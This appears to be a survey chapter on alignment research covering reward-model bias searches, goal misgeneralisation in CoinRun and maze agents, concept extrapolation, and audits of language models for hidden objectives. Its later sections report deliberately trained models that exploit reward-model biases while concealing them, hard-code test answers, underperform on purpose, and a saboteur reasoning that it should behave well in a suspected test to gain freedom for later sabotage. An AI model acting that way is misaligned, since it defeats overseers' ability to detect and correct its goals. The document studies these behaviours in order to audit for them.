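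Some researchers have therefore automated the search for possible biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The method found both known biases and new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured replies with redundant spacing or made-up content. They also give evidence that refining proposals over several rounds finds more biases than generating many at once and keeping the best.

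*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model's scores for 50 pairs of replies. It generates explanations for the scores, filters them with counterfactual tests and groups those that remain. This process identified six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training to counter these biases improved three reward models on two bias tests and largely preserved their general ability.

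Researchers can also search preference data for suspicious patterns before training a model on it. *UNMASK* (2026) tests many simple properties of text, such as length thresholds and counts of list items, to find which separate preferred from rejected answers. On the RewardBench 2 data, it found length, formatting and the language of refusals, though nobody had singled them out in advance. In the subset on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate properties passed the test. The search could not show whether that subset has no surface patterns or only ones that its list of properties cannot express. *UNMASK* also did not test whether any particular reward model relies on the patterns it found.

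Other searches look inside the reward model. *Sparse autoencoders* are networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such features, uses a language model to describe them, and sorts them by whether they correlate with human preferences. This sorting alone cannot separate wanted features from incidental ones, because both can correlate with preferred answers. An earlier online post, *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, expresses doubt that its own version could find spurious features across a large data set without guidance. It also questions whether the approach is better than reading the replies that the reward model scores highly.

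Automatically generated categories can also be uninformative. Belenky and colleagues first tried to find types of cheating in their data by grouping similar records, having a language model name each group, and retraining with the names as extra labels. The groups were almost unrelated to whether the agents had cheated, and the names depended more on how the prompt asking for them was worded than on the records.

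These searches show that unsuspected biases exist and that some are easy to find, but nobody knows how many they miss. Rediscovering length bias is a weak test, because the language model that proposes candidates was probably trained on text about it. A stronger test would be to hide an unusual feature in the reward model's training data and measure how often a search finds it.

After a search finds a feature, someone still has to decide whether it is incidental. Made-up content and redundant spacing are easy cases. *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers in the safety part of RewardBench 2. Refusing a dangerous request may be what people want, while the apology may only reflect how the models that wrote the answers usually phrase refusals. To separate the two, the designer needs answers that contain one without the other, and labellers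 who can say which they prefer.

Even a complete list of a reward model's biases would not show which of them a chatbot had learned to pursue. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits such biases and conceals that it does so.

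## Changing the environment to find an agent's learned goal

Even a flawless reward does not fully determine the goal an agent learns from it. Suppose the fruit seller gives her robot a point for each edible apple that reaches a customer, and checks every apple herself. In the training shed, the edible apples are always in the left-hand crate. The robot could learn to look for edible apples or to empty the left-hand crate, and it would earn every point either way. If somebody later swaps the crates, a robot that learned the second goal will work just as efficiently but deliver rotten apples.

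*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. The learned goal is a proxy that agreed with the reward during training. Unlike reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty reward, goal misgeneralisation leads an agent to score badly on a correct one.

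### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

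The number of coins the agent collected is a poor guide to its goal, because it ran into many by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

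When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored moved coins much less often, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. But the variety an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where a mouse has to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right-hand corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

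### Training on the exceptions

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why an agent can learn the wrong goal even if a few training environments distinguish it from the right one. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and the best possible average is 1. Training seldom finds the exact best policy, and if it can end with any policy within 0.02 of the best, it can end with this one. The mouse will get no reward if the cheese is never in the corner after training.

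Their remedy uses the *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$, which is how far its return $V$ falls short of the best return possible there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training tries to make the average return over a fixed collection of mazes as high as possible. *Minimax-regret* training tries to make the worst regret as low as possible. A second program, the adversary, looks for mazes in which the mouse's regret is high, and the mouse trains on those. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its return after training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whatever mixture of the mazes it then meets. (The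 proof assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze. If it cannot, a slightly weaker result holds.)

Existing methods only approximate this ideal. In the corner task, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes were exceptions, whereas all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced method could edit mazes to make similar ones, and it used a program to calculate the best possible return in each. It performed well in all three tasks tested, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was an exception.

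Without that program, the adversary has to use the highest return so far in a maze as its estimate of the best possible one. This was a problem in a task where the mouse collects keys and earns points only for opening chests. Most training mazes had many chests, and the mouse rarely did well by chance in the few that didn't. The adversary therefore underestimated the mouse's regret in those mazes, and the maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

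The method also needs a reward that is correct in the exceptional cases. If the fruit seller's reward counted stickers, the adversary would look for sheds where the robot misses stickers, and training would make the robot better at collecting them.

### Eliminating candidate goals

A designer who already has a trained agent can also use exceptional environments to find out what it has learned.

1. List the goals that fit everything the agent has done so far.
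2. Find an environment in which at least two of them call for different actions.
3. Run the agent there several times.
4. Discard the goals that do not fit what it did, add any new ones that its behaviour suggests, and repeat.

In CoinRun, at least three goals fit the agent's behaviour in training.

| Candidate goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
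| Reach the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Carries on through the wall |

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent's behavior was evidence against the first goal. They then made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, which was evidence against the second goal.

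The same experiment showed that different parts of an agent can follow different proxies. One output of the agent's network determines its actions, and another estimates the value of the current state. Training uses this estimate to improve the agent's choice of actions. The estimated value was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the agent walked past that point. A designer who looked only at the value estimates would have picked the wrong goal from the table.

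The crude rightward program picked up more than half of the moved coins, so only levels with the coin off the route to the end help tell the candidate goals apart. Agents also make mistakes, so one odd run should not rule out a goal. Suppose that in these levels an agent pursuing coins would miss one in ten, while an agent that only moved right would miss nine in ten. Each miss then multiplies the odds of "move right" over "reach the coin" by nine, and five misses in a row multiply them by 9⁵ = 59,049.

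*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a similar procedure for language models. The auditor first narrows down the candidate reward functions, then examines how uncertain the result still is, and finally trains a model on the inferred reward to see whether that reward is useful.

No finite number of environments can rule out every alternative goal. The designer may also find that she never decided which goal she wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The training reward fits both reaching lines and reaching yellow things, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on which the designer meant.

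### A missing skill or a different goal

The odds of 59,049 to 1 hold only if the five misses are independent. An agent that wants coins but can recognise them only beside a wall will miss all five for the same reason. An agent might also see the coin and want it, but never have learned to turn back, because every coin in training was to the right. Armstrong and colleagues show their trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with a coin in view behind the agent. It could be uninterested in coins, unable to recognise this one, or unable to go back for it.

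The designer can test the skills separately. In case the agent cannot turn back, she can put the coin on a ledge ahead that it can reach using only the kind of jump it made in training. It is harder to check from behaviour alone whether the agent recognises the coin. Using 950 images, Langosco and colleagues compared the network's value estimates with and without a coin in view and found no noticeable difference, but the network may still have detected the coin and used that information for something other than estimating value.

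Armstrong and colleagues later retrained their agent, rewarding it for reaching coins that had been moved. It collected noticeably more of them after 100,000 further steps, 0.05% of the original training. Such fast improvement suggests the agent already had most of the skills it needed, though it could have learned some of them during the extra steps.

Langosco and colleagues also use a general measure of goal-directedness, which Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

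$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The probability $p_{\text{agt}}$ is how likely the path is if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over a list of possible goals. The probability $p_{\text{dev}}$ is how likely the path is if the agent is following a mechanical rule $d$, such as "turn left at a wall", averaged over a list of rules. The weights $\eta$ in these averages express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If an agent earns little reward in a new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is usually higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$, its goal has misgeneralised. If $p_{\text{dev}}$ is higher, it has more likely lost an ability.

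They tried the measure on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid, after training with the target always on the same square.

| Path in the new environment | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Shortest route to the target's new square | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the target's old square | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, except where the path meets one memorised route | 0.07 |

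This measure separates wandering from purposeful movement, but it does less to settle the doubt about the CoinRun agent's goal. An agent might pursue coins but fail to recognise them and head for where they used to be. It would move as purposefully as an agent that simply aims to go right, so the measure would classify both as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues add that choosing sensible weights for the possible goals is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

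### Asking which goal is meant

In *concept extrapolation*, the learning system draws up the list of goals, whereas in the elimination procedure the designer does. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI that learns its reward from pictures of faces. The smiling faces all have "happy" written on them, and the rest have "sad". Once the AI can change the writing, it produces unsmiling faces captioned "happy". The reward it learned didn't distinguish the expression from the caption, because the two always matched in the labelled pictures.

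Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, in which the features that a goal was built on stop occurring together. In his talk slides, *“Generalised” models*, he counts wireheading and Goodhart's law as instances. He proposes that the AI notice when this happens, work out several reward functions that fit the labelled pictures but differ on the new ones, and have a person say which was meant.

Finding such reward functions takes unlabelled pictures in which expression and caption do not match. Armstrong and colleagues mention a method by Lee, Yao and Finn that gives one network several outputs. With two outputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, it minimises, in outline,

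$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\ell(f_1(x),y)+\ell(f_2(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,I_{\text{unlabelled}}\big(f_1(x);f_2(x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on a picture $x$ with label $y$, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The last term is the mutual information, which is how much one output reveals about the other on the unlabelled pictures. Suppose half of those faces smile and half of the captions are wrong. The expression then reveals nothing about the caption, so an output that follows the expression and one that follows the caption share 0 bits. Two outputs that both follow the expression share 1 bit, and the method penalises them for it.

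However, if only a tenth of the captions are wrong, expression and caption still have about 0.53 bits of mutual information. The method might then pair the caption instead with an irrelevant feature that also fits the labels but varies more independently of the caption in the new pictures.

The unlabelled data determine which candidates emerge. In Armstrong's example, an AI has to tell a picture of two handwritten zeros, one above the other, from a picture of two ones. The picture of zeros contains hundreds of features, because each curve of each zero is enough to classify it, though a person sees only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. The useful split is between top and bottom if the unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, and between left and right if they join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one.

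Armstrong and colleagues tried their own algorithm on CoinRun. The agent moved through 50 of the new levels without any reward and stored what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm used these records to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. They then built one agent that maximised the average of the two rewards, and another that maximised the reward a person had picked after looking at a typical high-scoring image for each.

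| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Crude rightward program | None | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | None | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | Unlabelled records | 65.42% |
| Reward that a person picked | Unlabelled records and one answer | 71.70% |

The improvement is real, but the paper's subtitle overstates it as a solution to goal misgeneralisation, since the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper gives no result for an agent trained with moved coins from the start, so it is unclear how many of the missed coins an agent could have reached. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, owns the algorithm, which makes the result hard for others to check.

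One answer was enough because there were only two candidates and one of them was right. More candidates would require few extra questions, since ten yes-or-no answers can single out one candidate in a thousand. It is harder to ensure that the list includes the intended goal and that the person can recognise it. Armstrong accepts that if an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal of producing such videos will always fit best, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised with the strawberry and the button. He believes the happiness of real people would be a strong enough runner-up to find without much trouble, but says he has not proved it.

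### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Researchers can test these methods on an agent that they have given a known goal. One such agent is the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released, which reproduces a model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). Its goal is to do whatever reward models rate highly. Whether a reply meets this goal depends entirely on outside evaluators, so the same reply could fail to meet it if reward models had different preferences.

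Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and to avoid revealing its objective. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. This is good evidence of a general goal, because a set of rewarded habits would not explain the new behavior.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. The successful teams could test the model's behaviour, inspect its internal activity and analyse its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

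People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used AI agents to do the audit. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. In one run, the agent suspected from the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Inspection tools and a search of the training data were crucial to finding the objective. The researchers had used this model while developing the agents, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar one.

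Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations showing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model, sometimes had one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

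| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reading the results of a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Altering its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

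One of the behaviours depended on an outside circumstance, the user's employer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic. But when it had the model write users' messages, the users in them said they came from Anthropic. The investigator then varied the user's employer and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The elimination procedure needs someone to suspect the right circumstance, and here the investigator learned it from the messages the model wrote.

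The investigator's success depended heavily on how the developers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned from documents, so the teams' success with it may overstate how easy it is to find goals that arise in other ways.

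Tools for inspecting internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training. In one case, a model faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to tests. An inspection tool correctly pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Altering a model to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

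### When a model recognises a test

In most of these experiments, the fact that somebody is testing the agent never changes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass them all, just as an agent following the noon rule passes every morning trial. Each candidate goal on the designer's list has another version that applies only outside tests, and no test that the model recognises can distinguish the two.

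The evidence that this can happen comes mainly from models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which reviewed the results and identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because a few clear cases got lost among thousands of conversations.

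In one conversation, someone without authority pressed a saboteur to release another AI model to outsiders. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have taken it for an obedient model, and its goal was revealed only because it had written it down. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they leave the study of models that recognise tests and behave well in them to future work.

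A designer could try to make tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary use, for instance by replaying real requests. She could also look inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with access only to models' behaviour could not identify those that deliberately underperformed. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code differently when it saw signs of a test. By altering its internal activity, they got it to behave as it did in ordinary use even when those signs were present. They could confirm this had worked because they knew how the model behaved in ordinary use. If a model's ordinary behaviour is unknown, the alteration might produce new behaviour, as it did with the models that confessed to imaginary faults.

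Behavioural tests and internal inspection are more useful together, because each can check the other. Inspection can suggest a goal or circumstance that nobody had listed, as it did with the bottled water, and a test can then show whether the suggestion is right. Inspection can also show that the model has recognised a test, in which case its good behaviour there is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. If nothing in the model carries information about whether it is being tested, its behaviour cannot depend on being tested, and the designer can rely on the result. It is much harder to show that this information is absent than to find it, because a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong tool.
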